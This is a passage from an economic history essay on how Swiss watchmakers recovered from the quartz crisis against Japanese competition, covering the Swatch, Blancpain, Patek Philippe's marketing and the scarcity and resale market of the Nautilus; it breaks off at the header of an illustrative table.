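These figures come from Donzé's study of Hong Kong. His history of the Swatch Group gives a steeper decline for Japan, from $2.8 billion in 1990 to $0.6 billion in 2009. The two series differ in what they cover, and 2009 was a recession year, so the true fall is somewhere between a half and four fifths. Both series also leave out watches that Japanese companies made abroad, so they measure the decline of watchmaking in Japan better than the decline of Japanese watch companies. Seiko already had three production subsidiaries in Hong Kong by 1976.

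Japanese makers responded with more technology, introducing solar-powered watches in 1995, a spring-driven watch with a quartz regulator in 1999 and radio-controlled watches in 2005. Donzé finds that these had very little effect on growth. One would expect this if buyers already had all the accuracy they wanted.

### The yen

A stronger yen may also explain Japan's decline. In September 1985 the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed at the Plaza Hotel in New York to push down the dollar. The yen rose sharply, which made goods made in Japan more expensive abroad. Donzé lists the stronger yen among the causes of the Swiss recovery, along with the Swatch and the reorganisation of Swiss companies.

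The accord did hurt Japanese watchmakers. A dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 and about 145 in 1990. Converted at the exchange rates of the time, Japan's watch exports were worth about 410 billion yen a year in the early 1980s and about the same in 1990, even using the higher dollar figure. Seiko's output had risen by more than 80 per cent since 1985, so Japanese makers were shipping many more watches for about the same total in yen.

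But the Swiss franc rose slightly more than the yen against the dollar, which bought about 2.45 francs in 1985 and only 1.40 in 1990. Swiss exporters had the same problem as Japanese ones and still pulled far ahead. Over the next two decades the yen gained about a fifth more than the franc, which is much too little to explain why Swiss exports more than doubled while Japanese exports at least halved.

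Hong Kong, by contrast, had tied its currency to the US dollar in 1983, so its watches became much cheaper relative to Japanese ones after 1985. This probably made cheap watchmaking leave Japan faster. The change in price would have mattered much less if buyers had seen some difference between the two countries' watches. When makers are interchangeable, a change in exchange rates can move an entire trade to another country. Swiss companies were increasingly selling watches that people wanted for reasons other than price, so they could charge more.

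### Seiko in 2026

Seiko is doing well again, partly by selling watches as the Swiss do. Seiko Group's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports sales of 335.7 billion yen, about $2.2 billion, up 10 per cent on the year before. Operating profit rose 45 per cent to 30.9 billion yen. Nearly half of sales now come from outside Japan.

Seiko's watches belong to a division called Emotional Value Solutions, which also includes the Wako shops in Japan. The division earned 28.5 billion yen on sales of 220.4 billion. The company credits strong demand in the United States, tourists shopping in Japan and a recovery in Japanese sales of its luxury brand, Grand Seiko. In an earlier report, Seiko Group (2025) attributes the improvement to a strategy, begun in 2017, of building up a few global brands, and describes a dramatic rise in Grand Seiko's overseas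 sales over the past decade, especially in America.

Seiko's long experience with quartz also helped it build other businesses. One division makes tiny batteries, and its sales to makers of medical equipment are growing. Suwa's early work on chips led it into electronics for other industries. These businesses may have been worth more to the companies than the lead in accuracy they grew out of.

### The Apple Watch

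By the 2010s most people who owned a watch also carried a phone that told the time. After Apple announced its watch in 2014, people again began buying watches for what they could do. Works in Progress describes the Apple Watch as a medical device as well as a timepiece, and reports that Apple and Rolex now compete to be the largest watch company by revenue.

Apple achieved this by adding functions that an ordinary watch lacks, such as tracking heart rate and showing messages, rather than by making time more accurate. Seiko had added functions too, but anyone could buy the parts for a calculator watch. An Apple Watch works with an iPhone and runs Apple's own software, so a cheap copy from another maker is not a real substitute. Function can evidently support a high price as long as buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere, and by about 1980 quartz accuracy had become easy to find.

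### The Swatch

In 1982, the Swiss banks that were keeping ASUAG and SSIH in business hired Nicolas Hayek, a Lebanese-born consultant in Zurich, to advise them. He recommended a merger, and the following year the two companies became SMH, which was renamed Swatch Group in 1998. Hayek and a group of other investors bought a majority of the shares in 1985. According to Works in Progress, he was chairman of SMH from the start, but Donzé, working from the company's annual reports, describes him as an adviser until 1986.

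The Swatch was older than the merged company. In 1979 engineers at ETA, ASUAG's movement factory, built a $5,000 quartz watch only 1.98 millimetres thick. They saved space by fixing the movement's parts directly to the back of the case, without a bottom plate. Two of their colleagues, Elmar Mock and Jacques Müller, began applying the idea to a cheap plastic watch. Mock ordered an injection-moulding machine for 500,000 francs without permission. His manager, Ernst Thomke, summoned him the same day, and Mock and Müller had two hours to sketch a watch that would justify the purchase.

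The Swatch had 51 parts instead of the 91 in a typical quartz watch. A machine could insert every part from above without turning the watch over, and ultrasonic welding sealed the plastic case. *How Leaders with Divergent Visions Generate Novel Strategy* (Raffaelli, DeJordy and McDonald, 2022) reports that a Swatch cost 80 per cent less to make than a typical mechanical watch.

Hayek believed that Switzerland could make such a watch only if labour came to less than 10 per cent of its cost, according to the watch magazine Revolution. If labour is half the cost, a competitor with very low wages can undercut the Swiss price by almost half, but if it is a tenth, even a competitor that paid its workers nothing would save only 10 per cent. Switzerland could therefore make cheap watches again, but only with very few workers.

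Seiko and the Hong Kong companies also had low costs, so SMH set the Swatch apart by selling it as a fashion item. It changed the designs regularly, hired artists, encouraged people to own several, and hung a 13-tonne working advertisement from a Frankfurt bank. The watch went on sale in March 1983 at 75 francs, or about $35. By 1988, 50 million had been sold, according to Revolution. A Swatch kept time no better than other quartz watches, but somebody who wanted a particular Swatch could not get it from Casio. Hayek said in an interview, quoted by the watch site aBlogtoWatch, that a country like Switzerland could make mass-market products only with "the fantasy and imagination of your childhood and youth".

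### How much the Swatch mattered

The usual story, which the company itself tells, is that money from the Swatch rescued Omega and the other old brands, and with them the whole industry. Donzé calls this the "legend of the Swatch". Because the company does not publish sales for each brand, he estimates the Swatch's share from Swiss exports of watches with non-metal cases, most of which were Swatches. These exports averaged 16 per cent of the group's sales in 1985–1990 and 22.8 per cent in the first half of the 1990s, and have been below 10 per cent since 1999.

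The export figures leave out Swatches sold in Switzerland and those with metal cases, and they include a few plastic watches from other companies. Helvea, a consulting firm, estimated 2006 sales of Swatches at 640 million francs, about twice the export figure. Donzé thinks that is much too high. Even by Helvea's estimate, Swatches made up only a sixth of the group's watch sales.

When a company is barely growing, a new product's share of total sales can understate how much it contributed. Exports of plastic watches rose by about 470 million francs between 1986 and 1993, their best year, while the group's total sales rose by roughly 780 million francs between 1986 and 1995. The periods differ slightly, but the Swatch probably supplied a large part of the group's growth in those years. Donzé accepts that it was a major source of profit for the restructuring. The legend is partly true of the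 first ten years but mostly wrong about the later boom.

### Shared movements and separate brands

Donzé gives more weight to two less dramatic changes. One was making all the brands' movements in the same place. Between 1984 and 1987, Omega, Longines and Rado stopped producing their own and began getting them from ETA, which automated production and cut the number of designs. Omega's range fell from about 1,600 models in the early 1980s to 284 in 1986, the year it returned to profit.

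The group made 3,329 watches and movements per employee in 1984 and 6,075 in 1992. It was at least as much a supplier of parts as the maker of the Swatch, though it preferred to talk about the Swatch. In 1986 it sold 30.8 million loose movements and 15 million finished watches. The loose movements brought in 326 million francs that year, about as much as exports of plastic watches, and more than a third of the movements went to customers in Switzerland.

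Many of those parts came from outside Switzerland. The group opened a plant in China in 1985, moved it to Thailand the next year and later added others in Malaysia and China. The share of its staff working in Switzerland fell from 80 per cent in the mid-1980s to 54 per cent in 1998.

The second change came in the 1990s, when the group stopped its brands from competing with one another. Omega and Longines had been rivals for a century and sold very similar watches. Management gave each brand its own type of customer and price range. The following figures are Helvea's estimates for 2006.

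| Brand | Price in francs | Sales, million francs | Share of watch sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breguet, Blancpain and three smaller luxury brands | over 10,000 | 494 | 12.6% |
| Omega | over 1,800 | 1,325 | 33.9% |
| Longines | 900–3,000 | 380 | 9.7% |
| Rado | 750–4,000 | 365 | 9.3% |
| Tissot | 300–900 | 395 | 10.1% |
| Swatch | under 70 | 640 | 16.4% |

Omega generated about a third of the group's revenue, twice as much as any other brand, by selling watches that were expensive but still within reach of many buyers. Hayek brought in Jean-Claude Biver, who had built up Blancpain by refusing to make quartz watches, to reposition Omega. The group's net profit rose from 3 per cent of sales in 1985 to an average of 11 per cent in the late 1990s and 16 per cent in 2005–2009.

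### Does a country need to make cheap watches?

Hayek's larger reason for wanting the Swatch was that he believed a country that stops making the everyday version of a product eventually loses the ability to make the fine version. If he was right, the luxury watch could not have survived long on its own, and other crafts should be careful about leaving the cheap end of their market to machines or foreign makers.

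He had two arguments. According to aBlogtoWatch, he feared that Swiss brands would end up buying movements from Japan at whatever price the Japanese asked. He also thought that the success of a $40 watch "helps the climate" for selling watches at $500 or $5,000.

Good evidence supports the argument about supply. In 1986 more than 98 per cent of the group's movements were quartz, and only about half a million were mechanical. So small a business probably could not have kept its own factories going, but ETA could sustain it alongside tens of millions of quartz movements. When demand for mechanical watches returned, ETA still had the machines and the people to make them. By 2002 the group was making an estimated 80 per cent of the movement blanks produced in Switzerland, including those inside many of its competitors' luxury watches. That year it announced that it would stop supplying blanks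 to other companies. The competition authority investigated and got the group to continue until 2010, which shows how hard it would have been for those companies to manage without it.

Yet Switzerland has since given up most of its cheap production while keeping the expensive kind. Exports fell from an average of 34.9 million watches a year in the 1990s to 25.5 million in 2001–2007, while their value kept rising. The group made 127 million watches and movements in 2004, when all Swiss companies together exported only 31 million, so about 100 million of the group's pieces must have come from factories abroad. By then most of Hayek's cheap movements came from Asia, though he liked to say that "we must build where we live". Works in Progress puts Switzerland's current share at 2 per cent of the world's watches and almost 45 per cent of the revenue.

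Japan made far more cheap watches than Switzerland in 1990, but this did not give it a large luxury business, so making cheap goods is clearly not sufficient for making fine ones. It is harder to say whether it is necessary, because Switzerland never stopped making cheap watches completely. The Swiss luxury brands seem to have needed a supplier of good, ordinary mechanical movements with enough customers to stay in business. Sales of cheap quartz watches funded that supplier during the 1980s, when there was hardly any other source of money for it. Later, demand from the luxury brands could sustain it.

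Expensive watches now also create demand for cheap ones. In 2022 Swatch sold a plastic version of Omega's Speedmaster, the watch astronauts wore on the Moon, for £240, over £7,000 less than the original. Crowds waited for days outside the shops. In 2026 Swatch and the luxury maker Audemars Piguet released a cheap pocket watch, the Royal Pop. According to Reuters' *Swatch reports stronger sales, but profit miss hurts shares* (2026), it helped raise the group's sales by 8.5 per cent at constant exchange rates in the first half of the year.

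The group still behaves as though Hayek was right, and this lowers its profits. Its operating profit in that half-year was 52 million francs on sales of 3.12 billion, a margin of under 2 per cent. The strong franc was much of the reason, but according to the jewellery magazine JCK, the group also chose to keep its production capacity and its workers rather than put them on shorter hours. Hayek's family still runs the company and can accept low profits for longer than most owners would. A maker of ordinary movements with less patient shareholders might already have closed some of its factories.

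## Blancpain and Patek Philippe: selling the mechanical watch as a luxury

By the early 1980s nobody needed a mechanical watch to know the time, so anyone selling one had to give buyers another reason to pay for it. A few Swiss companies offered the watch's age, handwork and high price as that reason, and by 1990 this was clearly working.

### Blancpain

Jean-Claude Biver was one of the executives who left Omega as it declined. In 1981 he and Jacques Piguet, who came from a watchmaking family, bought the dormant Blancpain name from Omega's owner, SSIH. They paid 22,000 francs according to Works in Progress, or 16,000 according to Raffaelli and colleagues. SSIH evidently thought the name was worth almost nothing. The partners had a stand at the Basel watch fair in 1984, where they slept in a borrowed camper van in a car park. They had only two models, so they left the display cases empty and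 talked to visitors instead.

Biver planned to present everything that quartz had made obsolete as an attraction. He promised that Blancpain would make only mechanical watches, and put the company in an old farmhouse to recall the Jura farmers who had made watches in winter. He delivered early watches himself and explained to buyers how much work had gone into them. Accuracy played little part in his pitch, and he liked to quote an Italian retailer who told customers, "you're a lord, and a lord doesn't need the exact time".

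In its first year Blancpain sold 97 watches for $75,000, or about $770 each. Within five years it was selling 3,000 a year for $9.4 million, or about $3,100 each, though the falling dollar accounts for some of that increase. Raffaelli and colleagues write that Biver restricted supply to make the watches seem exclusive. That may well be true of the later years, but in its first year the company probably could not have made many more watches than it sold.

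Blancpain's sales rose from nearly 9 million francs in 1985 to 56 million in 1991, growing by more than a third a year. SMH, the group that made the Swatch, bought the company in 1992 for $43 million, or roughly one year's sales. Blancpain was still tiny. Its 1991 sales equalled less than 1 per cent of Swiss watch exports, and it employed just over 100 watchmakers in an industry that had lost 56,000 jobs.

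### "Since 1735"

Blancpain's first slogan was "Since 1735 there has never been a quartz Blancpain watch", followed by a promise that there never would be. The first half was true, but it was not much of an achievement, because no quartz wristwatches were on sale until 1969.

Sources disagree on whether Blancpain was still open when quartz watches arrived. Raffaelli and colleagues write that it went out of business in 1961, while Works in Progress reports that it sold over 200,000 watches in 1971. Perhaps the company lost its independence in 1961 and SSIH kept using the name for some years. If it closed in 1961, it never had the chance to make a quartz watch. If it was still selling watches in 1971, it had a few years in which to make one, but it was also making watches in large numbers, which doesn't fit the image of a small workshop where craftsmen made each watch by hand.

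Biver began refusing quartz in the 1980s, though the slogan also implied that one company had been refusing it on principle all along. He had bought only a name, and he hired watchmakers who had lost their jobs elsewhere or would not work on quartz. Their skills came from the old industry, so the craft had more continuity than the company. Piguet's own family firm was moving to quartz at the time.

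After SMH, the largest watch company in Switzerland, bought Blancpain, SMH's head, Nicolas Hayek, ordered a sign for the farmhouse that identified Blancpain as a member of the group. Biver objected. He later told Raffaelli and colleagues that the more customers believed Blancpain was small, independent and made every watch by hand in a farmhouse, the better.

### Patek Philippe and Audemars Piguet

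Biver saw the watch as an artistic object and a way for its wearer to express something about themselves. Patek Philippe and Audemars Piguet, two of the most prestigious Swiss makers, had already been selling watches in much this way for over a decade. Works in Progress nevertheless describes Biver's idea as radical for its time and credits him with devising the approach that bigger companies followed.

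In 1968 Patek launched the Golden Ellipse, a gold watch shaped like a rectangle with rounded corners. Until then even the best companies had usually left case design to outside casemakers, and their watches looked so similar that people could tell them apart only by the name on the dial. Graham puts the height of those names at half to three quarters of a millimetre. Patek designed the Ellipse's case itself, so people could recognise the brand from the watch's shape. Graham estimates that this enlarged the visible brand from 8 square millimetres to 800.

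Patek also began to advertise how much its watches cost. In a 1968 advertisement, it explained why readers were "well advised to invest perhaps half a month's income" in an Ellipse. Patek claimed that its watches were the most expensive to make and that it produced only 43 a day, which would be about 11,000 a year if it meant working days. It mentioned that the watch was thin and finished by hand, but didn't mention accuracy.

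In 1970 Patek advertised a gold watch as a "$1700 trust fund". Graham compared its return with those of gold and American shares. A dealer today might pay $20,000 for the watch in unworn condition with its box and papers, a return of about 4.5 per cent a year. The same $1,700 would have grown to more than $200,000 in gold, at over 9 per cent a year, and to around $350,000 in American shares, at about 10 per cent a year.

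Audemars Piguet went further in 1972 with the Royal Oak, designed by Gérald Genta. It was made of steel but priced like a gold watch, and its metal bracelet continued the design of the case around the wrist. The company advertised it as "the costliest stainless steel watch in the world" and attributed the price to the time put in by "a vanishing breed of master watchmakers". This was Biver's argument, nine years before he bought Blancpain. Patek followed in 1976 with the Nautilus, a large steel watch also designed by Genta.

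Graham describes the early results of these efforts as moderately encouraging, and Patek's sales stayed flat from the early 1970s until the mid-1980s. Patek itself was unsure of the strategy. Bridge (2006) reports in *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry* that the company converted a significant share of its production to quartz. In its advertisements, Patek argued rather defensively that a quartz watch in a fine case took almost as much work as a mechanical one.

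### The bankers' watch

The watch that changed Patek's fortunes was much plainer than the Royal Oak. In 1984 René Bittel, the head of Patek's advertising agency, proposed making one design the company's standard model and building a campaign around it. He chose a small, round dress watch with a pattern of tiny pyramids around the dial, which Patek and others had used for years. The model, the 3919, became so popular with New York investment bankers in the 1980s and 1990s that people called it the banker's watch.

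Owners had to wind the 3919 by hand, which suggests that these buyers put very little value on convenience. Patek stopped talking about quartz, and by 1987 its sales were clearly rising.

Hank Edelman, who ran Patek in the United States, told Bridge that the critical step was deciding in 1984 to use the same advertising message worldwide. The company's chairman, Philippe Stern, compared a Patek to a painting and said it was "not really something to give you the time".

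### Accuracy as a threshold

But the 3919 was accurate enough for everyday use, which Graham argues was essential. He thinks mechanical watches could never have become luxuries if they had been wrong by a minute a day, because an expensive watch that inaccurate would have seemed shoddy. More generally, he argues that when people start buying a product for its brand, quality no longer sells it but still has to be good enough to protect the brand's reputation.

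If buyers need a watch to be only accurate enough, one that drifts two seconds a day is worth no more to them than one that drifts five, but one that drifts a minute is worth much less. Switzerland's official chronometer test uses a similar threshold. A movement passes if its average daily rate is between four seconds slow and six seconds fast, and a much more accurate one gets the same certificate.

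The best evidence for the threshold comes from Rolex. In 1977 it introduced the Oysterquartz, whose quartz movement was built at least as well as its mechanical ones. Buyers could now get a Rolex that kept far better time. Bridge reports that of the more than 600,000 watches Rolex made each year in the 1980s and 1990s, fewer than 1,000 were Oysterquartzes, and Rolex dropped the line in the early 2000s. These production figures partly reflect what Rolex chose to make, but the company is unlikely to have held back a watch its customers were asking for.

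### Seven hundred advertisements

Blancpain, Patek and Audemars Piguet are only three companies, and people remember them because they succeeded. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, looked for the same change across the whole Swiss industry. He collected every other watch advertisement from three watch journals in even-numbered years between 1970 and 2008. Of the 845 advertisements he collected, 700 were for Swiss companies.

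He then coded each advertisement for whether it identified the watch as mechanical or quartz, mentioned the year the company was founded, or referred to Switzerland. He also coded whether it linked the past with the future, used a metaphor, or claimed that the watch was useful, fashionable or a mark of status. Raffaelli, another professor and a research assistant had first practised on 100 other advertisements until they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Raffaelli coded the full sample, and the assistant independently coded a tenth of it as a check.

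Raffaelli used interviews and the industry's history to divide the years into three periods, in which the Swiss sold watches mainly as precision instruments, then as fashion, then as luxuries. He tested whether the periods differed using an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation between periods with the variation within them. If the periods were the same, a sample of this size would give an F above about 7 less than once in a thousand times.

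| Share of advertisements that | Precision, 1970–82 (148) | Fashion, 1984–88 (68) | Luxury, 1990–2008 (484) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name a mechanical movement | 44% | 16% | 63% | 33.8 |
| name a quartz movement | 43% | 52% | 7% | 95.7 |
| give the founding date | 5% | 21% | 28% | 17.8 |
| refer to Switzerland | 27% | 22% | 48% | 16.5 |
| link past and future | 9% | 16% | 31% | 15.7 |
| use a metaphor | 24% | 49% | 50% | 15.6 |
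| claim status or exclusivity | 18% | 29% | 57% | 43.5 |
| claim to be fashionable | 18% | 49% | 24% | 12.7 |
| claim usefulness | 71% | 59% | 64% | 1.8 |

Mechanical watches almost vanished from the advertisements and then came back. In 1984 only 8 per cent of advertisements named a mechanical movement, while 75 per cent named quartz. By 2006 the mechanical share was 78 per cent, and Raffaelli found no advertisements for quartz watches in 2006 or 2008. Pairwise tests showed that all three periods differed in how often advertisers named a mechanical movement. References to Switzerland were significantly more common in the luxury period than in either of the two earlier periods, and those two did not differ significantly from each other.

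Raffaelli is inconsistent about when founding dates became more common in advertisements. He writes that the luxury period differed from both earlier ones, but his table shows the precision period differing from both later ones. The table fits the percentages better, since the big jump is from 5 to 21 per cent. If the table is right, Swiss companies were already advertising their age in the mid-1980s, when most of them were still promoting quartz. No advertisement in the sample mentioned a founding date between 1974 and 1978.

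Claims of usefulness are the only ones that did not change significantly. This can still fit the idea that function had stopped selling watches, because Raffaelli's category is broad. One of his examples is a watch described as ultra-tough and waterproof. Companies could stop competing on accuracy and still assure buyers that an expensive watch was well made, as we would expect if quality had become a minimum requirement.

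The statistics are less reliable than they look. The test treats the 700 advertisements as independent observations, but a company that ran a campaign for years could appear many times. The middle period has only 68 advertisements. The main journal, the *Journal Suisse d'Horlogerie*, stopped publishing in 2000, so all later advertisements come from the other two, though Raffaelli found no significant differences between the three in the years when they overlapped. The large changes in status claims and quartz would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the smaller ones might not.

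Advertisements also show only what sellers thought would work, and these were aimed mostly at dealers, watchmakers and enthusiasts. Raffaelli's trade figures show how much the advertisements could differ from what people bought. In 2008, Switzerland exported 26.1 million watches, of which only about 4.3 million were mechanical. More than four fifths were quartz, yet no advertisement in his sample mentioned quartz that year. In the 1980s, by contrast, mechanical watches had nearly disappeared from the advertisements but still earned a large share of Swiss export revenue.

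The 2008 advertisements better reflected which watches brought in the most revenue. Mechanical watches accounted for more than 70 per cent of export revenue that year. Their average price was $2,612, compared with $211 for quartz watches. But advertising alone can't show whether companies persuaded people to want mechanical watches or noticed that people already wanted them. Raffaelli claims only that the change in message was associated with the return of demand.

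### When buyers came back

Sales figures are better evidence about buyers, and Graham uses them to date the turn to 1986. In 1985 Switzerland sold more watches, but revenue did not rise. He infers that the extra watches were cheap Swatches and that sales of mechanical watches fell, since revenue would otherwise have risen too. In 1986 revenue rose sharply while the number of watches sold rose only a little, so the average price went up. Graham attributes this increase to mechanical watches.

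The inference is reasonable but indirect, because expensive quartz watches would also have raised the average, and Swiss companies were still advertising quartz much more than mechanical watches at the time. He also doesn't give the figures or their currency. The dollar was falling in 1986, which would have made franc sales look larger in dollars.

Export figures by type of watch support a turn in the second half of the 1980s, but do not identify the year. The average price and number for 1985 imply mechanical exports of about 1.56 billion francs, and Bridge gives 2.45 billion for 1990. Revenue grew by more than half, while the number sold fell from 7.2 million to 2.2 million. The 1985 count includes loose movements, which exaggerates the fall, but the revival clearly came from much higher prices.

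*The Swiss Watch Industry*, a scholarly survey, dates the rebirth of the mechanical watch as a luxury later, to the early 1990s. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a rebirth. Rich buyers seem to have returned by about 1986, but quartz watches still earned the Swiss more than mechanical ones until around 2000. In 2005 Switzerland produced 3.4 million mechanical watches worth 7.16 billion francs, an average of about 2,100 francs each, up from 48.50 in 1975.

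### Collectors and auctions

Collectors were paying record auction prices for old mechanical watches when the industry looked finished, according to *Technology Re-Emergence* (2014), an article about Raffaelli's research. Raffaelli sees these sales as a signal to watch companies that the old technology still had value they were not exploiting. His journal article *Technology Reemergence* (2018) develops his account of how old technologies find new markets.

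A winning bid is better evidence of demand than an advertisement because somebody paid it. But the collectors were bidding for rare old watches, so their bids did not guarantee demand for new ones. The watch companies also helped create the auction market. Bridge reports that they sponsored auctions and made special editions for major sales. In 1989, for its 150th anniversary, Patek produced the Calibre 89, then the most complicated mechanical timepiece ever made, which sold for $2.7 million. Revolution describes Patek as the most dominant name at watch auctions in the 1990s.

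Collecting is now a large business. The three major auction houses sold a record $726.1 million worth of watches in 2025, according to Rapaport's *Finest Hour*. That total includes $80 million from private sales and a boutique run by Phillips, the largest of the three, so the auctions raised about $646 million.

### Strategy and luck

Graham, who knew some of the bankers who bought the 3919, gives more credit to them than to Bittel's advertising. They were young, newly rich and looking for ways to display their wealth. Graham suspects that the same advertising might have found no audience ten years earlier.

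Patek and Audemars Piguet had sent much the same message ten years earlier, and their sales had barely moved. This is strong evidence that the new wealth of the 1980s mattered, but it is not conclusive because the design and the campaign had also changed. The dollar was also unusually strong when the 3919 came out, which made Swiss watches cheap for Americans. But sales of expensive watches kept growing even though the dollar soon fell sharply.

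Bridge calls the 1980s "a conducive climate". He argues that very rich collectors got the attention, but the merely affluent bought most of the watches. His example is Cecil Harvell, a 38-year-old lawyer in Morehead City, North Carolina, whose wife gave him a $17,500 Patek. Harvell liked the statement it made and saw it as something to pass down in the family. Marketers at Cartier said watches had a "functional alibi", because a man who might feel uncomfortable in jewellery could say he needed to know the time.

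New wealth can explain why people bought more status goods, but not why they chose mechanical watches. According to Graham, most rich women were happy with a quartz Cartier. He thinks men adopted mechanical watches because they had few other acceptable ways to wear something expensive, and a gold watch was already respectable.

The history attached to the watches seems to have mattered as well. Seiko made fine mechanical watches, faced the same rich customers as the Swiss, and in 1981 bought a bankrupt Swiss luxury brand, Jean Lassale. But it had spent years presenting itself as a pioneer of high technology, and it could not sell luxury watches successfully outside Japan at the time. Hayek, with all of SMH's resources, tried to launch a prestige brand called Louis Brand, after the founder of Omega. It failed, and he bought Blancpain instead, for more than a thousand times what Biver had paid.

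Luck therefore probably determined when the market appeared and how large it became, while reputation and strategy determined which companies profited. Few people in the industry had predicted it. Patek had hedged with quartz, and as late as 1987 Hayek said that handcrafted watches in small numbers did not interest him as an industrialist. Biver did predict it, but histories of the industry cover successful bets much more fully than failed ones, so it is hard to say how good a bet the mechanical watch was in 1981.

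## The Patek Philippe Nautilus: why buyers queue for a less accurate watch

Patek Philippe had trouble selling the Nautilus when it launched in 1976. Philippe Stern, who later ran the company, called demand "modest". Henn, in *The Unlikely Icon*, a history based largely on auction records, suggests it was even weaker than that. Retailers didn't want to tie up money in a large steel watch, and the press mostly ignored it. By early 2021 the waiting list for a very similar Nautilus was more than ten years long. The watch still kept worse time than a cheap quartz one, so buyers must have been queuing for something other than accuracy.

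### From unwanted to unobtainable

Henn estimates that Patek made only 2,000 to 2,500 of the original model, the 3700, before dropping it in 1990, or fewer than 200 a year. Patek advertised it as one of the most expensive steel watches ever made. Yet the early Nautilus sat in shop displays, so scarcity and a high price evidently cannot create demand by themselves.

Large watches came into fashion in the late 1990s, and in 2006 Patek relaunched the Nautilus as the 5711, a steel watch priced at $17,200. Most buyers had to wait a few months. From 2008 the 5711 consistently sold at auction for more than its retail price. Henn describes how the shortage then increased demand. People talked about trying to get the watch, which made owning one an achievement, and the rising resale price attracted speculators, who left even fewer watches for everyone else.

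In 2021 Thierry Stern, Philippe's son and successor, ended production of the steel 5711. The following year Patek replaced it with the 5811, a very similar watch in white gold at about twice the price.

| Date | Model | Retail price | Resale price | Resale as a multiple of retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 5711, steel | CHF 28,000 | over CHF 100,000 | over 3.6 |
| December 2022 | 5811, white gold | $68,000 | $144,000 | 2.1 |
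| Mid-2025 | 5711, steel | $34,890 (last list price) | $91,000–110,000 | 2.6–3.2 |
| November 2026 | 5711, steel | $34,890 (last list price) | $114,526 | 3.3 |
| November 2026 | 5811, white gold | $82,021 | $168,862 | 2.1 |

The 2021 prices come from Monochrome Watches, and the 2022 prices from Hypebeast's *First Nautilus 5811 Sale Tests Market Auctioning for $144,000 USD* (2022). The 2025 prices come from Money Digest's *A Coveted Luxury Watch With Great Resale Value Could Earn You Millions*, and the latest from Faurote's *Nautilus vs Aquanaut* (2026).

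The table does not show the peak. Money Digest reports that the resale price of the 5711 rose 361 per cent between January 2018 and early 2022. By mid-2025 it had fallen back to roughly its early 2021 level, when 100,000 francs was worth about $110,000. The market has since recovered. *Luxury Watch Values in 2026* (Faurote, 2026) cites an index from the online marketplace Chrono24 in which Patek's resale prices rose 17 per cent in the year to September 2026, with three steel Nautilus models among the best performers.

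### How Patek sells it

Someone who asks for a Nautilus at a Patek boutique will usually leave without one. Graham writes that a customer must first buy several other Pateks, moving up through tiers of models, and then spend years on a waiting list. At one point, retailers stopped taking new names for the 5711, according to Hypebeast's *Patek Philippe To Bid Fond Farewell To Nautilus With a Final Edition*.

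Requiring a purchase history is supposed to discourage flippers, who buy a watch only to resell it at once. Patek does not restrict its less popular models as tightly, so they resell for less than they cost new. Wristcheck's *How Much Is a Patek Philippe Watch?* cites a small quartz model for women that resold in May 2026 for 21 to 24 per cent less than its $18,005 retail price.

But these losses may not be enough to deter flippers. Someone who bought a 5811 at retail in November 2026 and sold it at the market price would make about $87,000. If the other Pateks they bought each lost 24 per cent, they could buy about $360,000 worth before the losses used up that profit. This ignores tax and dealers' fees, but it suggests why Patek also monitors what happens to its watches after the sale.

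Patek investigates resales by buying back some of the watches. In a New York Times interview quoted by WatchPro, Stern said that Patek buys many watches on the secondary market each year "because we want to know why a watch is for sale". Patek can use the serial number to trace the dealer and the first buyer. Graham puts the repurchases in the hundreds each year. He writes that Patek cuts off customers who resell against its wishes, and sometimes a whole retailer if too many of its customers do so. Patek also dropped 60 of its 160 American dealers, though WatchPro reports that Stern said this was to leave enough stock for the others.

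### Is the scarcity artificial?

Stern says Patek cannot make enough watches. He told the New York Times in 2022 that 66,000 a year was the maximum, Time+Tide reports. Patek's 1968 advertisement implied about 11,000 a year, so output has grown about sixfold while the company's best-known watch has become harder to get. Henn says only a handful of polishers have mastered the alternating brushed and mirror-like finish on a Nautilus case and bracelet.

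A shortage of polishers could limit how many Nautiluses Patek makes, but it cannot explain why Patek stopped making the basic men's model in steel, since the white gold version needs the same kind of finishing. Revolution reports that Patek limits steel to about 25 to 30 per cent of its production, and Stern has said he did not want one model to become half the collection or more. Options' *Why Patek Philippe withdrew its bestselling Nautilus 5711 from production* reports that he also told the New York Times he had to protect his clients, and that to protect them, a Patek "must keep its value".

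Patek may really be limited in how many watches it can make in total, but the scarcity of the steel Nautilus was largely artificial. The company could have made more of them in place of models that resell below retail, and sold every one at the list price.

Holding back supply this way costs Patek money, at least in the short run. Henn points out that the company sells to retailers at a fixed price, so the resale profit goes to other people. Patek captured some of that profit by replacing a $34,890 steel watch with a $68,000 gold one. It may forgo the rest because the queue helps sell other watches. Graham, who describes Patek's business as managing an asset bubble, also thinks the company needs a wide gap between retail and resale prices as a safety margin. Many people now buy these watches partly as investments, and they might all try to sell if resale prices got close to retail.

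### Spoons, snobs and high prices

Long before the Nautilus, Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) gave the best-known explanation of why people pay more for a worse tool. Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon worth ten or twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one worth ten or twenty cents. The silver spoon is no better for eating with, and often worse. He argued that beauty doesn't explain the difference in price, because silver costs a hundred times as much as the cheaper metal without being much more beautiful. And if a close inspection showed that the "hand-wrought" spoon was a clever machine-made imitation, its owner would lose 80 or 90 per cent of the pleasure of it, though it looked the same. He concluded that much of what people call beauty is "our sense of costliness". He thought people were usually unaware of this, and that most of them just wanted to meet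 the standards of the people around them.

The percentages are Veblen's guesses, and his argument does not separate the price of a thing from its rarity. The economist Harvey Leibenstein did that in a 1950 article, which Knowt's *Study Notes on Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in Consumer Demand Theory* summarise. He defined a snob effect as people wanting something less because more people have it, and a Veblen effect as people wanting it more because it costs more. He also distinguished the real price, which the buyer pays, from the conspicuous price, which other people think the buyer paid. For most goods these are about the same. But someone who gets a 5811 from a dealer pays $82,021 for a watch that people may know sells for $169,000, so its conspicuous price can be about twice its real price.

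An example with invented numbers shows how the snob effect works. Suppose 10,000 equally rich people want a watch. Each would pay $20,000 for it if everyone had one, plus $15 for every person in the group who doesn't have one. The maker lists the watch at $80,000.

| Watches made | People without one | What each buyer will pay | Gap between that and the list price |
|---|---|---|---|
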